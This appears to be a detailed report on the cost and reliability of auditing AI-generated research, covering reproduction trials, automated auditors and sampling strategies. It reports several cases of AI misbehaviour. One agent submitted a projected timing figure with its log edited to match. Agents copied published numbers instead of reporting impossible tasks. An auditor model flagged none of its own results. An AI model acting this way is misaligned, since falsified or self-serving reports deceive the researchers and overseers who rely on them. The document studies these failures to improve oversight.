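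People still caught things the agent missed. In one session, the agent flagged a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the flag after the reviewer pointed to a figure showing that the two numbers measured different things.

Good records and more time may not be enough to catch flaws that someone has hidden on purpose. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full records and 90 minutes per project were little better than chance at telling deliberately flawed research from honest research.

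### How often the evidence is missing

XCIENTIST, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, links each claim to the evidence behind it during the research. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of records in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. A database of earlier papers stores the passages that motivated each idea. A list of the method's components tracks how each one changed. "Validation contracts" state in advance which code, comparisons and output files each stage must produce, and a separate agent checks that they exist before the next stage begins.

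Wang and colleagues use the term "claim drift" for a claim that the system still presents as supported even though it no longer matches its sources, code or experiments. A system can change its plan without claim drift if it updates its claims to match. In an early version of a traffic forecasting project, for example, XCIENTIST was supposed to add corrections to an existing model but replaced the model instead. It would have been claim drift if the final report had credited the result to the corrections.

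The audit covered three projects and checked up to three links for each claim: from the cited papers to the idea, from the idea to the code, and from the experiments to the conclusion. XCIENTIST's drift rates ranged from 3.6 to 16.7 percent, depending on the project and the type of link. Rates for three other systems ranged from 10 to 100 percent, and XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons.

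These rates are easy to misread because they also count links the auditor could not verify. The totals across the three projects show those links separately, and the last column shows the results when a model with web access rechecked them.

| System | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches found among these later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 (7%) | 1 |
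| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 (50%) | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 (59%) | 10 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 122 | 7 | 51 (42%) | 16 |

In the first audit, EvoScientist seemed as accurate as XCIENTIST, with confirmed mismatches in about 1 percent of its links. After the second look, the rate rose to 8 percent for EvoScientist and stayed at about 1 percent for XCIENTIST. The auditor had missed most of EvoScientist's mismatches because it could not find the evidence. FabScore has a similar weakness, since authors who withhold code receive fewer fabrication verdicts.

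For the three other systems, the second look at the 172 unverifiable links confirmed 113, found mismatches in 34 and left 25 undecided. Poor records therefore create work even when the research is correct. For every 100 links, an auditor would have to follow up about 50 for these systems and seven for XCIENTIST. If an expert spent ten minutes on each follow-up at $50 an hour, the work would cost about $415 for these systems and $60 for XCIENTIST.

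The real gap may be smaller. XCIENTIST's own developers designed and ran the audit, and their software may have been better at reading XCIENTIST's files than those of the other systems. Each system was also judged on its own claims, which differed in number and difficulty. When people reviewed 20 of the links, they changed six labels, all to "supported", five of them after finding run records or results that settled the question. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the three kinds of records separately, so it is unclear which helped.

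### The price of better records

XCIENTIST's largest one-time expense is probably its database, which covers about 50,000 computer science papers. A language model reads the full text of each paper twice, first for ideas and methods and then for baselines and datasets, and a third pass matches these to the reference list. If each of the first two passes uses 20,000 tokens per paper, together they use 2 billion. At the prices in the table above, the input would cost about $400 with Luna or $8,000 with Sol. Spread over 100 research projects, that is $4 to $80 each.

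The validation contracts require every project to run a separate experiment for each component of a method, with that component switched off. The memory system that XCIENTIST designed in another of the projects had five components, so a complete set of experiments would need seven runs: the baseline, the full method and five reduced versions. Without the component tests, two would be enough. Some of these tests were never completed, so Wang and colleagues do not say which components produced the improvement.

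Not all of this should count as an audit cost, because the component tests also improve the research. In the traffic project, switching off one filter barely changed the forecasting error, so XCIENTIST replaced that filter with something more useful.

DiscoveryAgent's records probably add less to the cost of a run. The checkpoints mostly save text the agents have already produced. Some summaries require extra model calls, but the research agents also use those summaries to remember earlier rounds. Queen and colleagues describe the system as expensive overall, and for that reason did not comprehensively test what each part contributes. The labeled Git history probably adds the least, since saving a version of the code takes seconds and needs no model call. Developers of other research systems could add it without redesigning anything else.

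## Human teams and AI on the same reproduction task

Queen and colleagues tested their audit agent with only eight reviewers. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 288 researchers tried to reproduce published social science. Some worked without AI, some had help from ChatGPT, and some left nearly everything to it. People wrote all the papers, but the trial gives a good measure of the hours needed to rerun a project and check its code by hand.

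### Seven hours for three tasks

The trial took place at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned the researchers to 103 teams of about three, then assigned each team to one of the three ways of working. Each team received an article and its replication package, which is the data and code that authors deposit so others can rerun their analysis. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few results central to the article's claims, look for coding errors, and propose and run two new robustness checks.

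The events used 12 papers in total, from economics, political science and psychology. The organizers had already reproduced the selected results with minimal changes, such as correcting file paths. They had chosen papers with coding errors that nobody had yet made public.

Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, the data or the code, so they uploaded the files to ChatGPT and followed its instructions. The main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. ChatGPT could run only Python, while the packages used the statistical languages Stata or R. When ChatGPT could not continue, people ran the code it suggested on their own computers.

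A team succeeded if the authors' code ran and produced numbers consistent with those in the article. The organizers classified an error as major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested, such as a wrongly constructed outcome variable. A missing software package was a minor error.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams (people) | 33 (92) | 35 (93) | 35 (103) |
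| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 (94%) | 32 (91%) | 13 (37%) |
| Average minutes to reproduction, successful teams | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The next table shows how much the other teams differed from human-only teams, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted these differences for the event, the software and the team members' experience, so they don't exactly match the raw figures.

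| Difference from human-only teams | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction rate, percentage points | −2 (−14 to +11) | −59 (−77 to −41) |
| Minor errors per team | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) | −0.3 (−1.0 to +0.4) |
| Major errors per team | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) | −1.3 (−2.0 to −0.7) |

ChatGPT made no measurable difference to the reproduction rate or speed, although AI-assisted participants later told focus groups that it had made them faster. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), reported median times of 78 minutes for human-only teams and 72 for AI-assisted ones. A typical assisted team may have been slightly faster, but a few took almost the whole day.

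Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, possibly because people with ChatGPT followed its suggestions and read less of the code themselves. The differences in minor errors are too uncertain to interpret. Human-only teams had found more of them than AI-assisted teams in the earlier version, but fewer in the final counts.

All of the teams missed most of the known errors, 85 percent on average. The adjusted results imply that human-only teams missed about 78 percent and AI-led teams 15 percentage points more. Teams also reported errors that weren't real, about two for every three teams.

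The organizers reproduced the selected results in every paper, yet every paper contained errors. In a study of housing discrimination, for example, the variable "of color" was zero both for people recorded as white and for people recorded as "other". The code runs without an error message and returns the published estimate.

### Person-hours per reproduction and per error

Brodeur and colleagues report how long successful teams took, but not when the others gave up. If the unsuccessful teams kept trying for all seven hours, the human-only arm used:

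- 31 successful teams × 1.37 hours × 2.79 people = 118 person-hours
- 2 unsuccessful teams × 7 hours × 2.79 people = 39 person-hours

That makes 157 person-hours for 31 reproductions, or 5.1 person-hours each. For major errors, the simplest calculation is to count the whole day as search time, which gives 644 person-hours (92 people × 7 hours) for 56 errors, or 11.5 person-hours each.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
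|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours, successful teams | 118 | 132 | 115 |
| Person-hours, unsuccessful teams, at most | 39 | 56 | 453 |
| Person-hours per reproduction, at most | 5.1 | 5.9 | 43.7 |
| Person-hours in the whole event, at most | 644 | 651 | 721 |
| Major errors found, all teams | 56 | 26 | 8 |
| Person-hours per major error, at most | 11.5 | 25.0 | 90.1 |

These are upper estimates because teams could leave early, the day also included the robustness checks, and one member may have rerun the code while the others looked for errors. But several teams worked on each paper and often could have found the same error, so the 56 finds are not 56 different errors. The effort per distinct error would therefore be higher than the effort per find.

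At $50 an hour, a reproduction cost about $250 in human time without AI, $290 with AI assistance, and $2,200 when AI led the work. The first two figures are close to what journals pay. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of $365 to reproduce a study from a leading economics journal, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks.

A human-only team spent up to 19.5 person-hours, costing almost $1,000, on a full day's attempt at all three tasks. FARS finished a paper every 2.51 hours, or 67 a week. If its papers took as long to check as the ones these teams checked, giving each a full day's attempt would occupy 33 people working 40-hour weeks, and reproducing a few selected results from each would occupy eight or nine.

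### What a 37 percent success rate is good for

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models gave no immediate advantage to people who were already supervising the work. But they think the 37 percent rate could be useful where there are too many papers, or too little money, for human review. They also regard it as a lower bound, because a purpose-built system could use better prompts, make several attempts in parallel and need less senior supervision.

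The trial doesn't show a saving in human time, because the AI-led teams used the most per success. Their members spent the day passing files and error messages between ChatGPT and their own computers. The argument for a saving holds only if the AI runs unattended. If it then reproduced 37 of every 100 papers for a few dollars each, people would have 63 left to try and save about 190 person-hours.

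The other 63 papers would not be suspicious, though. Every result selected for the trial was reproducible, so the auditor was at fault in all 22 failures by AI-led teams. A journal that treated "could not reproduce" as a warning would have had a false alarm rate of 63 percent. With 13 successes in 35 attempts, the true success rate could also be anywhere from about 23 to 54 percent, or somewhat outside that range if some papers were much harder than others.

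### Agents from 2026

GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and it had no good way to run the authors' code. Apparently nobody has repeated the randomized trial with newer agents, but several groups have tested them on similar tasks without human involvement.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh et al., 2026) tested agents on results from 54 papers. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, it included only results that had come out identically in three manual runs. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 got every task right for 78.0 percent of the papers. Codex with GPT-5.3 did so for 35.8 percent, and often failed because it couldn't install a missing package or fix a file path. Claude Code did equally well on papers published after its training data ended, so it probably wasn't relying on memorized answers.

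*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes a workflow in which Claude directs ordinary programs that download a paper's replication package, run its code and compare the resulting regression coefficients with the published ones. The workflow matched every coefficient in the main tables for 237 of 251 political science papers with usable data and code, or 94.4 percent. The median paper took less than ten minutes. Xu and Yang had repeatedly improved the workflow as new packages broke it, so an agent running such packages for the first time would probably do worse.

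The AI runs are also cheap. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* covers 16 psychology papers that had already passed a journal's human check. Given the authors' code, GPT-5.5 reproduced 73 percent of the targets (groups of values reported together) and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 70 percent. The median Claude run with code cost $1.92 and took seven minutes. All 70 Claude runs, half of them without the code, cost about $425 in total, or $6 each on average, so some must have cost far more than the median. At that average, checking a paper costs about $13.

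These figures allow a rough estimate of how the cost has changed since 2024. If an agent attempts 100 papers at $13 each and reproduces 78, and people then spend 5.1 hours on each of the other 22, the total is about $6,900, compared with $25,000 for doing all 100 by hand.

This assumes that the agent reports its failures. Alizadeh and colleagues tested that with the ten impossible tasks, for which the necessary data or code was missing. Both agents correctly reported the problem every time when they didn't have the paper. When they could read it, Claude Code was right only 63 percent of the time and Codex 90 percent, because they sometimes copied the published number instead. Ten tasks is a small sample, but an auditor can easily avoid the risk by hiding the reported values from the agent that runs the code and having an ordinary program compare them with the agent's results.

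There is much less evidence on whether newer models are better at finding errors. In *Can AI do replications?*, a researcher who had found ten problems in a published economics paper gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the paper and code to see if they would find them too. He graded their answers at 5.8 and 5.9 out of 10 on average. GPT-5.4 earned full marks on three problems, including a variable that the code calculated across different cities because the data was unsorted. These scores look much better than those of the 2024 teams, but he asked about one part of the paper at a time and did not test for false alarms.

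### From replication packages to AI-generated projects

The papers in these tests had unusually good files, which their authors had prepared for strangers to use, usually because a journal required it. Another study led by Brodeur (2026) found that more than 85 percent of published claims in journals with such rules were computationally reproducible. FabScore, by contrast, was inconclusive for most of the claims in the accepted Agents4Science papers. An auditor of papers like these would often spend the first hours finding out what is missing.

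Computing is also a much smaller obstacle in social science, where an entire package often runs in minutes. The 5.1 person-hours may still be a fair estimate of the human time needed to rerun a few results from a machine learning project, but computing costs are extra.

The findings on error detection are harder to apply to AI-generated research. A replication package normally holds the final data and code but no log of every analysis the researchers tried, so the teams could not have discovered a discarded result. An AI system's trace may include every analysis it ran, and a search for nine unreported seeds could take minutes if the files are in order. But the trace may also be far too long for three people to read in a day. The types of error also differ. Merging datasets incorrectly is a typical human mistake, while a script that generates fake measurements would be unusual in a journal's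 archive.

The most useful way to audit a script like that may be to ignore the code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents reproduced a large share of published social science results from the papers' text and data alone. An agent that did this for the invented paper would train its own baseline on the real dataset and would have no reason to arrive at 81.2. It would also make more mistakes than an agent that had the code. In the psychology test, Claude's success rate fell from 70 to 41 percent without the original code, so most mismatches in that condition were the agent's errors.

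## Who checks the automated auditor

Claude's errors in the psychology test were easy to recognize because people had already reproduced those papers. A new paper has no earlier reproduction to check against, so trust in an automated verdict has to rest on how often the auditor was right in other cases. Somebody has to measure that accuracy, and measure it again when the model or the kind of project changes, and the price of a single audit doesn't include this work.

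A check of an automated auditor has to measure both how often it flags sound work and how often it passes flawed work. FabScore's developers had experts check its flags but did not measure how many fabrications it missed.

### Two people and 818 outcomes

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Coding agents reran experiments from 36 papers accepted at ICML 2026, and each task was to reproduce one number from a paper's main tables. The agents attempted every task with the original code and with a tidied package containing repaired code, setup instructions and launch scripts. Two other agents, Codex and Claude Code, then audited the records to check whether the submitted numbers came from the intended measurements.

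A number can match the paper's and still be invalid. In one project, an agent had to measure how long a model takes to go through its training data once. Its run on part of the data took 32.5 seconds, but the agent submitted 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset, and the log was edited to match after the run ended. Both values fell within the range that Wang and colleagues accepted, so comparing numbers would not have exposed the substitution. Outcomes also counted as invalid if the agent copied a value, computed the wrong statistic or chose which result to report after seeing them all.

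Two people checked every task from eight randomly chosen papers. The 409 tasks were each attempted with both versions of the code, giving 818 outcomes. For each outcome, each person traced the number back through the commands, code and raw output, recorded a judgment, and then checked the other's. They found 39 invalid outcomes, 33 of them from the original code.

| | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) |
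|---|---|---|
| Invalid outcomes flagged | 31 of 39 (79.5%) | 24 of 39 (61.5%) |
| Invalid outcomes missed | 8 | 15 |
| Valid outcomes wrongly flagged | 4 of 779 (0.5%) | 4 of 779 (0.5%) |
| Share of flags that were right | 88.6% | 85.7% |

The false alarm rate is far below the 30 percent that Luo and colleagues measured in 2025, probably in part because of the procedure. One agent proposes a violation, a second tries to refute it, and any remaining doubt counts as a pass. That rule leaves people with fewer false alarms to check, but it may also have caused more missed violations.

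Overall accuracy is misleading here because so few outcomes were invalid. Codex judged 98.5 percent of the outcomes correctly, but an auditor that approved everything would have scored 95.2 percent.

The detection rates are also uncertain. Even if the 39 invalid outcomes were independent, Codex's true rate could be between about 64 and 89 percent. They were not, because several numbers often come from one run, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as separate draws. In the timing project, for example, one shortcut invalidated three results. Any violation that both people overlooked would also make the auditors look better than they are.

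Wang and colleagues do not report how long the two people took. If each spent ten minutes per outcome, the check would have taken 273 hours and cost about $13,600 at $50 an hour, though shared runs would have saved some of that time. The published costs also leave out the auditing agents, so it is unclear how the cost of the audits compares with that of checking them.

### An auditor that found nothing wrong with its own work

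Wang and colleagues also ran both auditors on the results from all 36 papers that matched the published numbers. This table combines the two versions of the code. Nobody checked most of these flags by hand.

| Agent that ran the experiments | Results audited | Flagged by Codex | Flagged by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,807 | 179 | 122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,773 | 86 | 47 |
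| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,800 | 51 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,952 | 53 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 flagged 122 of Gemini's results and none of its own. It may be lenient toward its own work, or it may accept the same shortcuts when auditing that it takes when doing research. Codex's 53 flags on Opus 5's results could also be wrong, but if they were as reliable as the ones checked by humans, about 47 were correct and Opus 5 missed all of those problems.

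The human check can't resolve this, because Wang and colleagues don't separate its results by the agent that did the work. Claude's 28 flags in that sample show that the outcomes weren't all from Opus 5. Its 61.5 percent detection rate may therefore be much too high for audits of its own results.

### How many verdicts to recheck

If the two people had saved time by checking only the 35 outcomes that Codex flagged, they would have learned that 31 flags were right and four were wrong. They would not have found the eight invalid outcomes that Codex missed, because those were among the 783 it passed.

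To find misses, a person has to recheck a random sample of the passes. If a share *p* of the passes is wrong, the chance that *n* random rechecks turn up no errors is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate is 5 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 60 rechecks is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. A person who rechecks 60 passes and finds no errors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 5 percent. For other sample sizes with no errors found, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of rechecks. The table gives exact sample sizes and assumes 30 minutes per recheck at $50 an hour.

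| To show that the error rate is below | Rechecks needed, if none finds an error | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 14.5 | $725 |
| 5% | 59 | 29.5 | $1,475 |
| 2% | 149 | 74.5 | $3,725 |
| 1% | 299 | 149.5 | $7,475 |

A single error among 60 rechecks raises the limit to 7.7 percent. To get back below 5 percent, the person would need 93 rechecks in total with no second error.

The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of audits. Sixty rechecks cost about $1,500 whether they are drawn from 1,000 verdicts ($1.50 per verdict) or 100,000 (1.5 cents per verdict). But the sample has to be random, and it should come from 60 different papers, because verdicts on the same paper could all depend on the same script.

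A 5 percent limit can still be too loose when flaws are rare. A random sample of 60 from Codex's 783 passes would have had a 53 percent chance of containing none of the eight misses. The person would then have concluded, correctly, that fewer than 5 percent of the passes were wrong. But 5 percent of 783 is about 39, and if Codex had missed that many flaws, its detection rate would have been only about 44 percent. A sample of 300 would have contained about three of the eight misses, enough for a rough estimate of the total.

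### One product, three jobs

Test cases with known answers can replace some of the human checking. Dong used them to test CrossAudit, an auditing product, on scientific code, reported results and data. Some of the results for GPT-5.6 Terra, the product's standard auditor, appeared earlier. Dong was testing his own product, but he preregistered the tests, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before the first model call.

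CrossAudit requires the auditing model to come from a different company than the model that did the work. Ordinary scripts first check what they can, such as whether a reported number matches its source file. The auditing model then lists objections, and an item counts as flagged if the model rates any objection serious enough to block the work.

| Job | Readings per item | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
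|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with the whole research problem given as the task | 8 | 87.7% of 81 | 68.7% of 150 |
| Code, with one step given as the task | 8 | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Reported results, with the same wrong number in every file | 4 | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables | 4 | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The first two rows cover the same programs and the same auditor. Each program solved one step of a larger problem, and with the first task description, the auditor sometimes flagged a program for not solving all of it. Rewriting the description nearly halved the false alarm rate but also lowered the detection rate by 15 points. An organization that edits its auditor's instructions should measure both rates again.

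In the results study, the scripts caught all 49 faults that made a report, results file and log disagree, but none of the 25 errors that left the three consistent. The model raised 23 flags on those 25 errors, and two of those flags were based on wrong calculations.

For the data study, Dong took 280 samples of 120 rows from four public datasets and put one fault into half of them. A script written from the datasets' documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. The model flagged fewer faulty tables and some clean ones, but together they flagged 112 of the faulty tables. The model was useful for faults that require some understanding of the columns. For instance, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometers, which is impossible, because the fault had converted the average to another unit. But it found none of the 20 tables with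 duplicated rows, which a script catches easily. Neither found any of the 20 tables in which some values of the outcome variable had been shuffled between rows.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the programs for the code study, flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables when used as the auditor, compared with four for the standard auditor. In at least 48 of the 67, it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong row count.

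Dong does not report a cost per audit. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a related version that ran in Dong's own computational chemistry project. The audits there took a median of six minutes, ranging from 3.7 to 18.2 minutes, but Dong and Chen give no price because they had not collected the token counts. They also did not record how much human attention the repairs took, though they call human time "the truly scarce resource".

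### An AI agent ran the tests

Claude designed, ran, analyzed and wrote up Dong's studies under his direction. A model from another company, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed every report, and no human rated anything. The detection rates don't depend on a model's opinion, since they come from numerical tests or from faults inserted for the study. But a model judged that eight of the 12 flags on clean results pointed to real defects. Some of the programs labeled faulty may also be correct, because an expert audit that Dong cites found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions.

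The automated checks on these studies also missed a serious mistake. In a related study of general-purpose code, the agent showed the auditor the wrong program in 384 readings. The checks passed because they confirmed only that the program was the same under every condition. The agent later noticed the error while reading a rating sheet. GPT-6 Astra's reviews caught many other problems, but each report needed three to 21 rounds, and the reviews were still finding substantive problems in the second-to-last round every time. Dong concludes that passing review filters out problems to an unknown degree. A person rechecking a few dozen random items would have given a better idea of what problems remained.

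### New models and new kinds of projects

A newer model is not necessarily a stricter or better judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same machine learning research proposals. One version of Qwen was more lenient than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score but still wrote comments specific to each one, so a person who read only the comments might not have noticed that the scores no longer distinguished most of the proposals. These models scored short proposals and did not audit code, so the changes could be larger or smaller for a trace-level audit.

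Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of proposals of known quality before relying on it. If it no longer separates good proposals from bad ones, it should not be used. If it only scores everything a little higher or lower, a simple correction may be enough. The 200 calls would cost more for a trace-level audit, $6,000 at the estimated $30 each for a STAI-X paper. They would require little new human work, though, because people only have to label the test set once.

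Providers can also change a model without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing items with fixed human labels into the regular workload. Those items never change, so a lasting shift in their scores points to a change in the judge.

Old test items can't show how an auditor handles new kinds of work. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people when the cases it receives change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that even moderate differences in a judge's error rates between the models it evaluates can badly distort comparisons of them. The gap between Claude's flags on Gemini's results and its flags on its own suggests that such differences can be large.

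Each new research system therefore needs new human rechecks, drawn from that system's papers. An organization that audits five systems and wants the 5 percent limit for each would need about 300 rechecks, or 150 hours of expert time. A major new version of any of the five would require another 60 rechecks.

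## Choosing what to audit when not everything can be checked

An organization that receives hundreds of AI-generated papers at once will rarely have the money and experts to audit them all in depth, so it has to choose which papers to examine and which claims to check. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) treats this choice as a budgeting problem and sets out what an auditor has to weigh. Qian and Ge have not built or tested a system.

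### Three costs and a spending rule

Qian and Ge divide the cost of an audit into three parts. Representation cost is the effort of making the work checkable, for example by linking each number in a paper to the log line it came from. Checking cost is the time, computing and money that the checks use. Trust cost is the effort of measuring how reliable the checks are, for example through the 60 human rechecks described in the previous section.

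A "verification graph" links claims to pieces of evidence, such as log lines and configuration files, and records whether each piece supports or contradicts a claim. It also records which claims depend on others, which commands and settings produced the results, and what each check costs. Before starting, the auditor states what the audit is testing and what counts as evidence, because otherwise two auditors could mean different things by "verified".

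The auditor then needs a plan that assigns checks to claims. Qian and Ge's rule is to choose the plan π that maximizes

E[AuditSuccess(A, Y, π; S)]

subject to

Costⱼ(A, Y, π) ≤ Bⱼ for j = R, C and T, and Faith(A, Y; S) ≥ τ

Here Y is the AI system's output, A is the graph built from it, and S is the auditor's statement of what the audit tests. R, C and T stand for representation, checking and trust, and each has its own budget, B. Faith measures how accurately the graph represents the work, and τ is the lowest acceptable value. The auditor picks the plan most likely to give a correct verdict. The plan must stay within all three budgets and use a graph that is accurate enough. A verdict is correct if it identifies a serious flaw or passes a sound paper.

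The budgets are separate because audits may use resources measured in different units, such as expert hours and GPU time. Qian and Ge would add these resources together only if the auditor had fixed the conversion rates in advance.

This rule defines the goal but not how to reach it. To calculate the expected success, an auditor needs to know how common each flaw is and how often each check catches it, and few of those rates have reliable estimates. A rough substitute is to start with the checks that have the highest chance of exposing a serious flaw per unit of cost.

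### A three-second check

Qian and Ge illustrate the rule with an invented case. An AI agent reports that its method scores 58.1 on the test set of MATH, a collection of math problems, compared with 52.3 for the baseline. Both scores are accurate, but the baseline was scored on a different version of the test data, labeled "test_v1" instead of "test", so the claimed 5.8-point improvement is based on an invalid comparison.

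The auditor's budget allows either opening five pieces of evidence or rerunning the method once. Using the graph, the auditor opens the two result lines, which match the paper, and then the two settings that specify the test data, which differ. This takes about three seconds and uses four of the five allowed pieces of evidence. A rerun takes about 40 minutes on a GPU and uses the whole budget, but it produces 58.1 again and doesn't reveal the mismatch in test data.

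The rerun takes 800 times as long as comparing the settings, so the auditor should compare the settings first, even if the rerun were 100 times as likely to expose a flaw.

The three seconds don't include building the graph, and the check works only if the settings are recorded truthfully. If the baseline's configuration file listed "test" while the code loaded "test_v1", the comparison would not reveal the mismatch. Qian and Ge worry about this because the audited system produces much of the evidence. Its records can start to look easy to check without becoming more accurate. This can happen by accident, through training that rewards good-looking records, or through deliberate deception.

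### How many claims to sample

When an auditor has no idea where the flaws are, the obvious approach is to check a random sample of claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what a clean sample is worth. If a paper has *n* claims, *f* of them bad, and the auditor checks *b* at random, the chance of missing every bad claim is:

C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. For a paper with 48 claims, the average in the FabScore study, 12 checks leave 36 claims unchecked. If two claims are bad, the chance that both go unchecked is 36/48 × 35/47, or 56 percent.

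| Bad claims among 48 | Chance that 12 random checks hit at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% | 6 |
| 10 | 96% | 12 |
| 5 | 78% | 21 |
| 2 | 44% | 37 |
| 1 | 25% | 46 |

Sampling a paper's claims works well when many are fabricated but poorly when only a few are. The three FARS papers in which FabScore found fabrications had about two fabricated claims each, so an auditor would have to check most of the claims in such a paper. If each claim needed its own session at the $0.60 assumed earlier, 12 checks would cost $7.20 and 37 would cost $22.20.

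Finding no errors in a sample of claims can also be weak evidence that the whole paper is sound. Suppose that half of all papers have two bad claims and the other half have none. If an auditor checks 12 claims in a paper and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the paper is sound rises only from 50 to 64 percent.

Bańka and Chudziak also show that the same number of checks misses more flawed documents when the documents are longer. If two claims are bad and an auditor checks five, a flawed document passes 22 percent of the time when it has ten claims and 88 percent when it has 80. For a document that passes to have an 80 percent chance of being sound, the auditor needs to check five of ten claims or 40 of 80, again assuming that half of all documents are flawed. Simulations with labeled statements from fact-checking datasets matched these figures, but they assumed that every check was correct,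 so they mostly confirm the arithmetic. Real checks make mistakes, which would make a pass even weaker evidence that a document is sound.

An automated system can add true but trivial claims to a paper with almost no effort, whether or not anyone intends to hide something. The added claims make a fixed number of checks less likely to catch a particular bad one, so auditors should set the number of checks in proportion to the number of claims, or limit how many claims a paper may contain. The earlier finding that 60 rechecks are enough for any number of verdicts still holds, because those rechecks are used to estimate an error rate, which doesn't require finding a particular bad item.

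Random sampling is also inefficient when many numbers come from the same script. Suppose the 48 claims come from six scripts, eight from each, and a bug in one script makes all eight of its numbers wrong. Checking one claim from each script is certain to catch the bug, while checking six claims at random has a 69 percent chance. But if only one of the eight numbers is wrong, checking one claim per script would usually miss it.

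Sampling makes the most sense for expensive checks. A coding agent can read the evidence for every claim in one session, as FabScore does. An auditor can then sample claims to rerun or show to an expert.

### Sampling papers to measure or to deter

An auditor can also sample whole papers to estimate what share of a batch is flawed. Suppose an organization thoroughly audits 60 randomly chosen papers from a batch of 400 and finds flaws in six. Its best estimate is that 10 percent of the batch, or 40 papers, are flawed, though the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 percent. This estimate helps the organization decide whether to trust the system that wrote the papers. But the audit doesn't identify which of the 340 unaudited papers are flawed, so a reader of one of them knows only the general risk.

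Random audits can also discourage careless work, because nobody knows in advance which papers they will cover. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) proposes thoroughly auditing a random share of accepted papers, for example by rerunning their code. In their model, researchers divide their effort between being right and looking good. As checks become rarer, looking good becomes more rewarding, and past a certain point researchers' best strategy is to put no effort into being right.

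*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) offers some older support for this idea. It simulated laboratories that compete by publishing more papers. Without audits, 99.8 percent of the simulations ended with the highest possible rate of false findings. The researchers then added random audits that removed the worst laboratories and led related ones to take more care. The benefit depends on how strongly laboratories react, which the researchers had to assume.

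Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the audit rate. If auditors check 5 percent of papers and catch 80 percent of flaws, a flawed paper has a 4 percent chance of exposure. To deter its author, the penalty would have to be more than 25 times what the author gains from the paper. You et al. suggest publishing audit results as additions to the paper, "corrective rather than punitive", which seems fair to honest authors but may be too mild to deter dishonest ones.

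Mass generation can make deterrence easier because each additional paper raises the submitter's chance of being audited. Someone who submits 100 papers under a 5 percent audit rate has a 99.4 percent chance of having at least one audited. If a serious flaw in one paper led to audits of all the others, careless mass submission would become very risky. An AI system may not respond to that risk, but the person or company that runs it probably would.

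### Which papers to audit first

Random sampling doesn't use what the auditor already knows about the papers. An auditor who wants to find as many flawed papers as possible should use triage, based on who wrote the papers, what a quick check found, or how much harm an error could do.

Suppose a batch of 400 papers contains 200 from each of two systems. Flaws appear in 10 percent of the first system's papers and 50 percent of the second's, the rates FabScore found for FARS and MLR-Agent, so 120 papers are flawed. The organization can afford 100 thorough audits, and each one catches any flaw present. A cheap model check flags 78.3 percent of flawed papers and 30 percent of sound ones, the rates Luo and colleagues measured in 2025.

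| How the organization picks 100 papers | Flawed papers found, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| At random | 30 |
| At random from the weaker system | 50 |
| At random from all flagged papers | 53 |
| Flagged papers from the weaker system | 72 |
| 80 flagged papers from the weaker system and 20 random papers from the rest | 62 |

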